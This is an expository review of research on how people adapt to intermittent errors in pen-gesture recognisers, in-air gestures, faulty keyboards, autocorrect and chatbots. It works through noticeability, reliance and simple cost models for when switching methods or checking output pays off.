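# How users adapt to intermittent AI errors: noticeability, predictability and reliance

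## What counts as adapting to a machine that sometimes fails

An intermittent error is a failure that occurs on some uses of a machine but not on others that look the same to the user. *Workarounds vs workthroughs* (2006), a short piece by a software engineer, describes an eleven-year-old Volvo that sometimes would not start. The owner drove it for several months while looking for the cause, then found that the engine always started if the driver moved the shift lever while turning the key. Given this information, the mechanic expected to find the broken part easily.

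A car that will not start is easy to notice, and this owner looked for the fault in the car. Errors by other machines can be harder to notice or to trace to the machine. When a phone keyboard replaces a correctly typed word or a chatbot invents a fact, the user may see nothing wrong, or may see the mistake and assume it was their own.

Adaptation here means a lasting change in how someone uses a system in response to its errors. Swearing at the system or briefly avoiding it does not count. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) found from interviews and a survey that people often stopped using their assistant for a task it had got wrong, but soon went back to using it much as before.

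### From an error to a changed habit

To repair a single mistake, a user has to notice it, decide whether it is worth fixing, work out how, and fix it, and new errors can occur at each step (Stuerzlinger, 2020, *Better User Interfaces for Occasionally Failing Technologies*). Changing a habit takes more, because the user has to notice the failure, blame the system for it, connect it with some kind of input, know another method, and judge the change worth the effort.

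Users often fail to notice errors. Noticeability is the probability that a user detects an error when it occurs, or soon enough to act on it. *Predicting and Reducing the Impact of Errors in Character-Based Text Entry* (Arif, 2014) found that people typing short phrases caught almost half of their errors immediately. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) cites earlier research in which users without visual cues missed more than half of speech recognition errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 187 chatbot users about hallucinations (fluent answers that are false), and 14% could not say whether they had ever encountered one.

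Noticing a failure does not ensure that people adapt well to it. In *Fast and Frugal Operators Sub-Optimally Adapt To Machine Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson studied operators of a simulated machine that had backup instruments in case the main ones failed. In previous studies, trained operators had settled on a poor decision rule instead of using the backups. One possible explanation was that they had missed the malfunction, so the researchers added warnings that nobody could overlook, but these did not help.

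Users can also blame themselves for a system's failures. Baughan and colleagues found that they tended to do so when a request had more than one reasonable meaning and the assistant picked the wrong one. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) studied 215 speakers of American dialects that speech recognisers handle badly. Many understood that developers had not built the systems with them in mind, but still took the failures as a sign of their own inadequacy. They adapted by over-pronouncing words or dropping their dialect. Self-blame therefore need not prevent adaptation, but it can lead users to change how they speak instead of trying another method.

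The next step depends on predictability, which is how well a user can tell, before use, whether the system will fail on a given input. A user who can tell has some idea of the error boundary, the division between inputs the system handles correctly and inputs on which it fails. According to Stuerzlinger, people often have no such idea because recognition software reacts to tiny variations in the input, updates change its behaviour, and most people do not understand how it works. The failures then look random to users, who have no basis for forming a new habit.

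A user who finds the pattern in the errors still needs an alternative to switch to. Arif points out that people with only one set of gestures cannot switch when it is faulty, and expects that most of them would give up the system in real life.

Time alone is not enough for people to adapt. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) followed people at home for four weeks and found no clear improvement in how often they resolved the assistant's errors.

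Stuerzlinger's summary is that people do adapt, but only to errors they notice, that occur often enough and reliably, and where the benefit is high enough. By "reliably" he probably means that the same action repeatedly fails in the same way, given what he writes about errors that look random. The summary omits blame and the need for an alternative, although the same slides recommend giving users options that are easy to discover. It rests largely on gesture experiments, which Arif and Stuerzlinger published as *User Adaptation to a Faulty Unistroke-Based Text Entry Technique*. That is narrow evidence for a claim about people and machines in general, but the claim is testable. If any one of the four conditions is missing, users' habits should not change. This could be tested on keyboards, speech recognisers, alarms and chatbots. Language models matter most here, since their errors are often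 rare, varied and hard to see.

### What people do about it

The possible responses differ mainly in how much the user has to know.

- Routing around means using another method for the inputs on which the system fails, while still using the system for the rest. It wastes the least, and it requires a fair idea of the error boundary.
- Extra care means drawing the letter slowly or speaking with exaggerated clarity. It helps only if the failure depends on how the user performs the action. Against an injected error, which experimenters insert at a rate they control, it typically does nothing.
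- Checking means letting the system do the job and then inspecting the result. Among Ryser and colleagues' respondents, 38% said they always verified a chatbot's output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did.
- Switching entirely needs an alternative but no knowledge of where the faults lie. Arif and Stuerzlinger (2012), in *How Do Users Adapt to a Faulty System?*, saw it in a pilot study: people who could not tell which letters the software misread used the alternative for almost all of them, just to be safe.
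- Abandonment means giving up the machine, and perhaps the task with it.
- No change means absorbing the errors. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents had grown suspicious of ChatGPT and used it no less. Some users, Arif and Stuerzlinger add, come to treat a fault as a feature.

The categories are hard to tell apart in practice. Another of Ryser and colleagues' respondents went back to ordinary web search and used ChatGPT less as a source of information. This may be a step towards abandonment, or it may be routing around if the person still used the chatbot for other tasks, such as drafting letters.

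### Relying too much and too little

Reliance is acting on a system's output, or on its silence, without checking it. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or avoiding output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces these ideas to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well merely by complying, without showing any ability to tell good advice from bad.

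Users can trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others, so a single scale from too little trust to too much does not describe their reliance well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found both errors in the same experiment. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct advice, and bad advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

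General suspicion leads users to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Whether participants looked anything up depended mostly on the individual. 82 people consulted sources other than AI on all six questions and 63 on none, and the correctness of the chatbot's answer made no detectable difference to whether they did so.

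Rejecting a correct answer and acting on a wrong one also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument about community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The argument is sound as long as the fallback is decent. When the alternative to the machine is a tired person's guess, underreliance can do just as much harm.

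### When a change is worth the effort

Two simple rules make "worth the effort" more exact. The first concerns switching to another method. Let p be the error rate of the present method, meaning the share of uses on which its output is wrong, and q the error rate of the alternative. Let c be the cost of one error and s the extra cost of using the alternative once. Errors cost p × c per use on average with the old method and q × c with the new one, so switching pays when

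(p − q) × c > s.

Suppose a recogniser misreads a letter 10% of the time, the alternative fails 1% of the time, and an error takes 1.5 seconds to correct. Then the alternative saves time only if it takes less than 0.09 × 1.5 = 0.135 seconds longer per use, and a slightly awkward movement would take up that margin. The rule also leaves out the time needed to find and memorise the alternative. If that takes ten seconds, even a method that is otherwise just as fast needs about 75 uses to make up the time. People who put up with a letter that fails one time in ten may be lazy, or they may be roughly right that switching isn't worth the time.

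The second rule is for checking. Let d be the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss avoided by finding it, and k the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × d × L > k.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive an expression of the same form from a fuller model of a worker who can hand a task to an AI system. They define L more precisely, as the difference to the worker between success and failure, multiplied by the chance that the worker gets the task right on the second attempt, minus the cost of redoing it. They also let d rise with effort at a diminishing rate, because a quick look catches glaring errors but subtle ones take more work to find.

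Suppose a check takes one minute, finds 80% of errors, and saves an hour whenever it finds one. At an error rate of 5%, it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes per use, well over the minute it takes. At 0.5%, it saves only 0.24 minutes, so the user does better to skip it. The break-even error rate is about 2.1%. The table gives the average time lost per use, in minutes, to checks and uncaught errors.

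| Error rate | Cost without checking | Cost with checking | Cheaper choice | Errors that slip through under that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.6 | check | 1% of uses |
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.24 | do not check | 2% of uses |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 1.06 | do not check | 0.5% of uses |

The user who stops checking at 0.5% loses 0.3 minutes per use, while the careful user of the worse machine loses 1.6. Less checking therefore doesn't prove that anyone is worse off. In the middle row, the machine improves from 5% to 2%, and the sensible user stops checking. The total time lost falls, but twice as many errors get through. If someone else bears the consequences of those errors, the improvement leaves that person worse off. Huang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which a worker's rational choice to check less harms the institution that employs them. Researchers on automation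 monitoring still dispute whether people who check less are being rational.

Both rules depend on numbers that usually nobody knows. The value of d can be far lower than it seems. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, which used questions chosen partly because the available sources conflict, visiting ordinary websites did not measurably improve accuracy. And users can estimate p only from the failures they discover. If a machine errs 5% of the time and a user notices a third of the errors, the user will put the error rate at about 1.7% and stop checking when it is still worthwhile.

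### How often a fault shows itself

A user has to encounter a fault before making any of these calculations. In Arif's gesture experiments, each participant drew every letter 90 times in a session of roughly an hour. Over 90 uses, an input fails 4.5 times on average at an error rate of 5%, and 0.9 times at 1%. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in 90 uses is about 1% at the 5% error rate (0.95^90) and about 40% at the 1% rate (0.99^90). At the 1% rate, then, about 40% of users would finish the session with no reason to think that anything was wrong with that letter. Arif left a 1% error rate out of those experiments because errors would be too rare to study in so short a time.

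Low noticeability makes this worse, because users can't learn from failures they miss. If users notice only half of the failures, 64% of them will notice none in 90 uses at the 1% rate. Even a user who notices every failure needs about 300 uses of the same input to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% fault at least once, and one failure in 300 is weak evidence that this input is less reliable than similar inputs.

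## A gesture recogniser that misreads certain letters

People can learn about a fault in an hour if it is frequent and the input it affects comes up often. Arif and Stuerzlinger created both conditions in two experiments on pen gestures, published in 2014 and described more fully in Arif's dissertation of the same year. They wanted to know whether people learn to draw a letter another way when the software keeps misreading it.

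### Seven letters, three of them faulty

Participants wrote single letters with a digital pen on a tablet. They mainly used Graffiti, an alphabet that Palm introduced for its pocket computers in 1997, in which each letter is a single stroke that looks much like the printed letter. The software also accepted Unistrokes, an older single-stroke alphabet with simpler and less familiar shapes. An earlier comparison had found no significant difference between the two in speed or corrections, so Arif assumed that people who switched to Unistrokes would do so to avoid errors.

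The experiments used only seven letters (B, D, O, Q, R, W and Y), so that each would come up often. For each participant, the software picked three of them at random and misread them at fixed rates. Someone who drew a correct D might hear a "ding" and see an O or a B. The faulty letters varied between participants, so one awkward letter could not produce the results by itself. The software injected errors into Graffiti but not Unistrokes. In a pilot test without injected errors, it read about 99% of gestures correctly, so the experimenters controlled nearly all of its errors.

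Twelve people took part in each experiment, and none had used a pen device before. The three faulty letters failed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in the high-error experiment, and 5%, 7.5% and 10% in the low-error experiment. The other four letters had no injected errors. Each participant drew 630 letters, 90 of each, in random order, and the session took 50 to 90 minutes.

Participants had to redraw a misread letter until the software recognised it. To limit frustration, Arif injected no errors into these retries, which made the faults milder than real ones. A letter with a 30% error rate takes 1.3 strokes on average when retries are error-free, compared with 1/0.7 = 1.43 when every attempt can fail at that rate.

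The Graffiti shapes stayed on the screen throughout. Participants had to tap a letter's Graffiti shape to see its Unistrokes alternative, which appeared for two seconds. Before the session, the experimenter showed them how to find the alternatives, told them that the system might misread letters they had drawn correctly, and said they could use Unistrokes for any letter it often misread. Participants did not know how many letters were affected or how often the system would misread them. The experimenter also asked them to put accuracy before speed and warned that drawing more slowly might not help.

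### How often people switched

The table shows how often participants used Unistrokes and how many strokes they needed per letter. The last column roughly estimates how many strokes per letter they would have needed if nobody had switched, calculated by adding the injected error rate to the figure for reliable letters in the same study.

| Study | Injected error rate | Use of the alternative | Strokes per letter | Estimate without switching |
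|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-error | 0% | 8.5% | 1.11 | – |
| High-error | 10% | 31.85% | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| High-error | 20% | 27.59% | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| High-error | 30% | 55.19% | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Low-error | 0% | 1.09% | 1.07 | – |
| Low-error | 5% | 6.48% | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Low-error | 7.5% | 5.74% | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Low-error | 10% | 22.69% | 1.31 | 1.17 |

In both studies, people switched methods most often for the letter that failed most often. They still drew the 30% letter in Graffiti almost half of the time, although they knew how to find another method.

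Switching did not clearly save participants effort within the hour. They needed fewer strokes than estimated only for the 30% letter. For the 10% letter in the low-error study, they needed 1.31 strokes, against an estimated 1.17. They may have misdrawn the unfamiliar shapes or lost their rhythm after an error. The estimate is crude, and the groups were small.

Participants had little to gain by switching anyway. In the high-error study, a stroke took about 0.65 seconds. Excluding reaction time to the "ding", someone who never switched lost about 18 seconds to the 30% letter over the whole session and about 6 seconds to the 10% letter. Tapping for the alternative, waiting for it to appear and memorising it could easily take that long, so a participant who stayed with Graffiti may have known that the letter was faulty.

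All 24 participants named the worst of the three faulty letters, but 14 missed at least one of the other two, even though the task had only seven letters, an audible signal for every error and about an hour of practice. After the high-error study, 59% of participants (seven of the twelve) named all three faulty letters, 33% named the two worst, and 8% named only the worst. After the low-error study, 25% named all three, 58% named the two worst, and 17% named only the worst.

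Arif also divided each letter's 90 appearances into nine blocks of ten to see how habits developed. In the high-error study, use of the alternative grew across the blocks at every error rate, quickly at first and then more slowly. A power function, which can describe this kind of growth, accounted for 74% to 96% of the variation in the block averages. In the low-error study, it fitted well only for the letter with a 10% error rate, and it accounted for less than 1% of the variation for the letter with a 7.5% error rate.

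Participants began to use the alternative more for the 5% and 7.5% letters only in the last three blocks. In those blocks, a statistical test separated all three faulty letters from the reliable ones, though the same test had found no such groups across the whole session. Arif seems to have chosen these blocks after seeing the graph, so the result is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. However, the participants' own accounts support it. Three quarters of them said they had spotted the 5% and 7.5% letters only shortly before the end, which must include people who had spotted just one of the two.

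### Do more frequent errors bring faster adaptation?

Arif and Stuerzlinger conclude that people adapt faster to an error that occurs more often. The letters with the highest and lowest error rates in each study fit this conclusion, but those in between do not. Participants used the alternative slightly less for the 20% letter than for the 10% letter, and slightly less for the 7.5% letter than for the 5% letter. In the high-error study, the test found a reliable difference between the 30% letter and all the others, but none among the rest, including between the 10% letter and the letters with no injected errors. Stuerzlinger later presented these results as three distinct levels (0%, 10–20% and 30%), which suggests a steadier rise than the dissertation's test supports.

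One explanation is that people cannot easily tell neighbouring error rates apart. Most participants in the high-error study said they could distinguish the 10% letter from the 20% letter only towards the end. Arif points to an experiment with a faulty keyboard, where error rates of 10% and 20% also produced similar results.

Alternatively, people may respond to the number of failures they have met rather than the failure rate. A letter that fails 30% of the time will have failed about three times after ten appearances. At 5% this takes 60 appearances, which is roughly when participants began to change how they drew the 5% letter. If people adapt after about three failures, they will adapt sooner to frequent errors but will eventually adapt to rare ones too. If they respond to the rate, they might never find a 5% fault worth adapting to, however long they use the recogniser. The experiments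 cannot separate these explanations, because every letter appeared equally often. A useful follow-up would give one letter a 5% fault and 600 appearances, and another a 30% fault and 100 appearances, so that each failed about 30 times.

The 10% letter was the only faulty letter type common to both studies. It was the least faulty of the three in the high-error study and the most faulty in the low-error study, yet participants used the alternative for it more often in the high-error study (32% against 23%). They also used the alternative more often there for letters with no injected errors (8.5% against 1.1%). Subtracting the rates for error-free letters leaves a similar extra response to the 10% letter in both studies, about 23 and 22 percentage points. Participants who met more errors overall seem to have become readier to switch for every letter, and then reacted to the 10% fault on top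 of that. However, this compares two small groups of different people, so the pattern may be due to chance.

Some of the switching may have had nothing to do with errors. Unistrokes have shorter strokes, and Arif cites research that found them quicker to draw. In both studies the letter with the most switching also had the shortest average drawing time, although the differences were not significant. A participant who discovered a Unistrokes shape because of an error may have kept using it because it was quick.

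The experiment also helped participants adapt. The "ding" made every error easy to notice, and the experimenter told participants that the system might be at fault and showed them the other method. Participants only had to find the pattern and decide whether switching was worth the effort. Someone with a real pocket computer would have had none of this help, so these rates probably overstate how often such a person would switch in the first hour. On the other hand, an hour is very little practice for a device that people use every day. Arif defends the short sessions by arguing that people judge a product early and may give it up before any long-term learning can occur.

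Arif also infers that a recogniser must be well over 90% accurate before people find it hard to distinguish from a perfect one. This inference rests partly on comparisons that found no significant difference, but with only twelve people, that is weak evidence that no difference exists. The final blocks of the low-error study suggest that, with enough practice, people begin to avoid a letter that the software reads correctly 95% of the time.

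### Switching away from everything

In a 2012 workshop paper, Arif and Stuerzlinger had tried even higher error rates. Twelve people drew the same seven letters, and the software misread three of them 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. Both alphabets were visible throughout, with the Graffiti shapes larger. Again, participants used the alternative more as the session went on, and how much they used it varied with the error rate.

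The dissertation's experiments are better evidence than that paper, whose statistics need some caution. The paper used a test that assumes a separate group of people for each error rate, but every participant experienced every rate. It reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between error rates, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. It also gives the block size as 210 letters in one place and 280 in another.

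The workshop paper also records what people did besides switching. The researchers measured each participant's average time for each letter while the software was working properly, then counted every slower stroke as "extra care". Many strokes would be slower than average by chance, so the comparison between letters matters more than the count. From block to block, extra care became rarer for the reliable letters and more common for the faulty ones.

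Drawing more carefully could not prevent the injected errors, but it was reasonable to try, since a real recogniser does read neat letters better. In one of two pilot studies for the experiment, the people who took extra care had usually identified the worst letters correctly, though they did not know what caused the errors. In the 2014 experiments, where participants had heard that drawing slowly might not help, drawing time did not differ significantly between error rates.

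The other pilot found that people hardly reacted to error rates below 10% per letter. The late change in the low-error study suggests that they had encountered too few errors, since people with a 5% error rate do react, but only after several errors.

The near-total switching mentioned earlier also occurred in the pilots, among people who could not tell which letters were faulty. If three of seven letters fail 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, as in the main 2012 experiment, the average error rate is about 13%, and every letter carries that risk for someone who cannot tell which ones are faulty. If Unistrokes almost never fails, switching for all seven letters avoids the same errors as switching for the three faulty ones. Switching for the other four means using more unfamiliar shapes for no benefit, but this takes little extra effort with both alphabets on the screen.

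Over longer use, wholesale switching can also turn from a precaution under uncertainty into permanent underreliance. People who stop drawing a letter in Graffiti no longer find out whether the software can read it, so they cannot discover that four of the seven letters worked all along, or notice if an update fixes the other three.

In the 2014 experiments, where each alternative took one tap to reach, average use of Unistrokes for reliable letters stayed low. Hiding the shapes may have discouraged people from switching for everything, but the low average doesn't rule out that some individuals did. If one participant in twelve had used Unistrokes for every reliable letter and the other eleven never had, the average would have been 8.3%, close to the 8.5% in the high-error study.

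Based on the experiments, Arif suggests that software could keep count of which gesture a person uses for each letter, and make the alternative the main one if the person prefers it. This would help people who have already found a good alternative, but not those who have yet to identify the fault. It might also make unnecessary changes permanent for people who have stopped using the main gesture for every letter.

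### When there is no other gesture

In the two pilot studies in *Error Behaviours in an Unreliable In-air Gesture Recognizer* (Arif, Stuerzlinger and colleagues, 2014), people had no other input method to switch to. A Kinect, a motion-sensing camera, tracked their hand movements in the air. In one pilot, 14 people moved a hand forwards, left, right, up or down on instruction, and the system recognised about 94% of the gestures. In the other, seven people used such movements to change the channel and volume on a simulated television, and the system recognised about 93%.

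Performance did not clearly improve in either pilot. In the instruction pilot, the error rate over four blocks was 7.4%, 8.3%, 5.1% and 3.3%, but the fall was not statistically significant. In the television pilot, it was 6.7%, 4.7% and 8.9% over three sessions. A moderate improvement could easily go undetected in samples this small. Five of the seven users in the television pilot thought they had become faster, but their action logs showed no significant change.

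Practice could not have removed most of these errors, because the system caused 80% of them in the instruction pilot and 91% in the television pilot. But when a gesture failed, television users quickly grew impatient and kept repeating it without giving the system time to respond, which caused further errors. About 60% of errors took more than one attempt to fix. In interviews, all the participants described their reaction as instinctive.

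The pen and in-air studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. The in-air faults were real, not injected in a pattern the researchers had chosen. Still, the television users were in a position common outside the laboratory. They noticed every error, knew that the system was often to blame, and could do nothing useful about it.

### How many errors people will put up with

Arif and colleagues describe a recogniser with 94% accuracy as unreliable because of an older finding that people need at least 97% accuracy to consider such a system useful. The finding comes from a 1994 conference paper on handwriting recognition by LaLomia. MacKenzie and Chang (1999), in *A Performance Comparison of Two Handwriting Recognizers*, summarise it as showing that users will accept error rates of up to about 3%. Later work on gestures, including Arif's dissertation, used the same threshold.

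Even for handwriting, the accuracy people accept varies with the task. MacKenzie and Chang also cite a 1995 study by Frankish, Hull and Morgan, in which people accepted lower accuracy for a diary entry than for a fax. In MacKenzie and Chang's own experiment, 32 people tried two commercial recognisers, which read between 87% and 94% of characters correctly depending on the software and settings. Participants were still confident about using them for simple jobs like filling in forms, but less so for writing a whole document.

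That experiment also shows that faults confined to certain letters occur in real products. With capital letters allowed, one recogniser misread the small "l" more than 95% of the time, usually as a capital "I", because it treated a plain vertical line as a capital "I", and most people write a small "l" that way. Adding a curly tail didn't reliably help, since both recognisers regularly misread the result as a capital "L". A user could have found the fault within minutes and still had trouble finding another way to write the letter that worked.

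The second threshold in this literature is a 40% error rate. Arif reports that people abandon a gesture system at about that rate, citing *Investigating user tolerance for errors in vision-enabled gesture-based interactions* (Karam and Schraefel, 2006). Stuerzlinger's slides reverse this, stating that people abandon systems "below 40%". *A framework for research and design of gesture-based human computer interactions* (Karam, 2006), which gives the full account of the experiment, concludes that people may tolerate error rates of up to 40% before they choose another method, provided that the other method is not close at hand, but its data do not show people giving up at that point.

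Karam gave 46 students puzzles, reading and building tasks at a desk. They could move to the next page of instructions by waving at a camera or pressing a key. A hidden experimenter operated the system in place of a real recogniser, and it failed to respond to a set share of the waves, from none to 40%. The keyboard was at the far side of the desk for some participants and directly in front of others.

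When the keyboard was out of easy reach, the error rate did not significantly affect how often people waved. The 40% in the later citations was the highest error rate in the experiment. In a pilot, Karam raised the rate to 60% before participants showed frustration and chose the keyboard. When the keyboard was in front of them, people waved significantly less at a 10% error rate than at zero. Karam stopped testing higher rates in that setting because most people preferred the keyboard.

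These results are less reliable than the citations suggest. Each of the roughly fourteen combinations of error rate, keyboard position and time pressure had only about three students, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of the error rate. The statement that most people with a nearby keyboard preferred the keyboard is also hard to reconcile with Karam's averages for that position, which show them using the gesture for 89% of pages under time pressure and 97% without time pressure.

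The contrast between the keyboard positions is still plausible. It follows from the rule for switching, in which the error rate matters only relative to the time and effort the alternative takes. A key press is quicker than a wave, so when the keyboard is at hand, the key is the better choice even if the camera never fails, and any error is one more reason to use it. If people have to stop what they are doing and reach across a desk, they may well prefer to wave again. A tolerance threshold for gestures therefore depends as much on where the keyboard was as on how many errors people can bear.

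The type of error also mattered. Karam tested false alarms, in which the system responds to a movement that was not a command, only in the pilot. The main experiment left them out because designers can usually adjust a recogniser's sensitivity, and because two types of error would have been harder to control. Pilot participants reacted to false alarms by keeping their gesturing hand out of the camera's view, and some did the puzzles with one hand. Two asked to have the system turned off. People who had patiently repeated failed waves changed their whole way of working after false alarms, because they had to guard against every movement rather than just wave again.

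### Gesture input in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the faulty-letter experiments with more people or over several days, but recent studies show that newer equipment still fails often enough for the question to matter. In *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026), 69 people had an error rate of 1.8% when they pointed at targets by hand and 19.1% by gaze. *Evaluating the Viability of Additive Models to Predict Task Completion Time* (2026) reports failure rates in augmented reality from 4% with a handheld controller to 25% when people looked at an object and tapped their fingers in the air. These figures include users' own slips as well as recognition errors, so they are not directly comparable with an injected error rate.

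The 25% figure arose because the headset often missed a tap, so people tapped several times. By the time a tap registered, they had often looked away from the object, and the attempt failed. As with the simulated television, the obvious response was to repeat the gesture, which produced a new error.

Software can correct some of these errors. *Sticky and Magnetic* (2026) tested nine people who selected objects by looking at them and pinching their fingers, and the most effective correction method removed an average of 39 errors per session. People don't have to adapt to the errors that software corrects, but the remaining ones may be harder to learn from because they will be rarer.

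*Magic Pen* (2026) comes closer to studying adaptation. It compared three ways of switching a pen between modes while marking up a document: a menu, automatic switching by fixed rules, and automatic switching by machine learning. Eight participants liked the rules best, seven the menu and three the machine learning. Participants said they had strongly adapted the way they worked to suit the rules, although nobody had explained the rules to them. The researchers hypothesise that this may be why errors were less frequent with the rules than with machine learning, but the experiment did not test this separately. If they are right, participants learned what caused the errors and changed their strokes while continuing to use the method. People in the faulty-letter experiments could not adapt in this way because the errors were injected.

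## Typing with faulty keys and automatic correction

In the pen experiments, a "ding" marked every misread letter. Keyboards usually give no such signal. Typists have to spot a wrong letter on the screen, often while typing the next few. The later they spot it, the more they have to delete and retype.

### How soon people notice a wrong letter

Arif measured how long twelve fast typists took to notice their own mistakes. They copied short phrases on an ordinary keyboard and corrected each mistake when they noticed it. They used Backspace for 99% of their edits, so the number of characters they deleted shows how long they took to notice. They made about half of the corrections immediately after the wrong letter, and about 98% within five characters, counting the wrong one.

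The chance of first noticing an error shrinks by about the same proportion with each further character. If it halves each time, from 50% at the first character to 25% at the second and so on, people will have noticed 97% of errors by the fifth, which is close to what Arif observed.

These percentages cover only the errors that people corrected, so they measure how quickly typists notice an error but not how many errors they miss. Correcting was close to a reflex for these typists. In another part of the study, Arif disabled the correction keys and told participants to ignore mistakes, but they often tried to fix them anyway before remembering that they could not.

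### What a correction costs

In *Predicting the Cost of Error Correction in Character-Based Text Entry Technologies*, Arif and Stuerzlinger (2010) modelled the time that errors add to typing. To correct a letter, the typist has to realise what went wrong, move a finger to Backspace, press it and type the letter again. Call the time for this T. Let p be the probability that a character comes out wrong, whether through the typist's fault or the keyboard's, and let n stand for the probability of noticing an error. In the dissertation's version of the model, the average extra time per character, counting the characters that come out right, is

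p / (1 − p) × n / (1 − n) × T.

The fraction p / (1 − p) is slightly larger than p because people also make errors while correcting errors. In Arif's typing study, about 7% of all errors happened during a correction.

The fraction n / (1 − n) is meant to account for late corrections, which take more keystrokes. Taken literally, it implies that someone who always notices errors at once would lose infinite time to them, so the formula can't reliably predict the effect of a change in noticeability. Arif assumes that noticing works the same way on any keyboard where people enter one character at a time. If n is always about one half, the fraction is about 1, and the time lost rises almost in proportion to the error rate while errors are fairly rare. The model predicts that people's own mistakes add about 0.1 seconds per character on a standard keyboard and 0.8 seconds on an old phone keypad,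 where many letters need several presses.

### A keyboard that errs at random

To test the model, Arif gave twelve experienced typists a keyboard whose software sometimes replaced the letter they pressed with a neighbouring one. An H, for example, could come out as Y, U, J, N, B or G. Text entry researchers inject errors partly because people type very carefully in a laboratory and make few errors, as Komninos, Nicol and Dunlop (2020) explain in *Investigating Error Injection to Enhance the Effectiveness of Mobile Text Entry Studies*.

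Each participant copied 240 phrases, 48 at each of five error rates (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20%). Arif told them that the keyboard sometimes made mistakes and asked them to correct errors as they noticed them.

At injected error rates of 1% and 2%, participants typed about 7 to 8% more slowly than people in a pilot without injected errors, but Arif found no significant difference. At 5%, performance fell by about 26%, and at 10% and 20%, typing speed roughly halved. In the main statistical test, the 10% and 20% rates differed significantly from the lower three, but 5% did not differ significantly from 1% and 2%, so the 26% drop is less certain than the halving.

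Arif explains the weak effect of the lowest rates by noting that experienced typists get about 1.8% of characters wrong themselves. On a keyboard with a 1% fault rate, they cannot easily tell its errors from their own. At 20%, a 30-character phrase contains six injected errors on average, and few people would mistake all of those for their own.

The results fit the model only loosely. People in the pilot typed about 58 words per minute, or one character every 0.21 seconds. With n at one half, the drops in speed imply a correction time of about 1.4 seconds at the 5% rate, 1.9 seconds at 10% and 0.8 seconds at 20%, although the model assumes one value for all three. Arif suggests that participants treated the keyboard at 10% and 20% alike, as "just an unreliable system". They may also have watched the screen so closely at 20% that they caught errors sooner, or they may have left more errors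 in the text, which does not lower the measured speed.

Participants could correct these errors but not avoid them. In the gesture experiments, particular letters failed, and each had an alternative shape. Here any key could fail at any moment, and participants had no more reliable way to type a letter. Extra care could not prevent injected errors, so the only useful adaptation was to check the screen more often. Arif did not analyse whether people noticed errors sooner as the error rate rose. The rate also changed after every 18 phrases, including practice, so participants had little time to form a habit.

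### When autocorrect picks the wrong word

A faulty key leaves a wrong letter in the word the typist is still writing. Autocorrect typically replaces a word after the typist has started the next one. The replacement is also a real word, so it does not look like a typing error.

In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) analysed 150 people who each copied 30 phrases on their own phones, using the researchers' autocorrect instead of the phone's. The autocorrect replaced 1,238 words, and 7% of the replacements were wrong. Participants undid 30% of the wrong replacements at once and left 36% in the text, either because they did not notice them or did not care. Fixing a wrong replacement took 5.5 seconds on average. In phrases that needed ordinary corrections, participants spent 2.7 seconds on them.

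By these figures, leaving autocorrect on is sensible. If each correct replacement saves an ordinary correction of 2.7 seconds, 100 replacements save about 250 seconds, and fixing the wrong ones takes about 25. This slightly overstates the time saved, because people would not have noticed and fixed every typing error themselves. Autocorrect also leaves two or three wrong words in the text, and how much they matter depends on who reads them.

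The researchers found no significant effect of autocorrection on typing speed, but they compared phrases in which autocorrect had replaced something with phrases in which it had not. People had usually mistyped a word in the phrases it changed, so the comparison doesn't measure how fast they would have typed with autocorrect off. The researchers also found that choosing a suggested word took about two seconds longer than typing one, but participants used suggestions mostly for longer words, which take longer to type anyway.

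Many wrong replacements involved names such as Dowd or Omaha. Autocorrect errors are therefore more predictable than those of the faulty keyboard, and someone who has spotted the pattern can check the names and skim the rest. People interviewed for *Auto-Cucumber* (Alharbi and Stuerzlinger, 2022) also mentioned trouble with surnames and mixed languages. One had typed a slang word in place of somebody's surname in a group chat. Participants reported checking more carefully before sending a professional email or a text to their parents, which fits the rule for checking, since an uncaught error causes a larger loss there.

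### Keeping a feature that sometimes fails

The same study tested different failure rates. Twenty students, in four groups of five, copied 30 phrases each. The first group had perfect autocorrect, which was possible because the software had the target phrases. Autocorrect chose a wrong word 10% of the time for the second group and 20% of the time for the third. The fourth group had no autocorrect.

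Participants with perfect autocorrect typed fastest and were the least frustrated. Those with a 20% failure rate and those without autocorrect reported the most frustration and effort, but typing without autocorrect was more mentally demanding than typing with a 20% failure rate. People with perfect autocorrect or a 10% failure rate spent less time reviewing each phrase before moving on.

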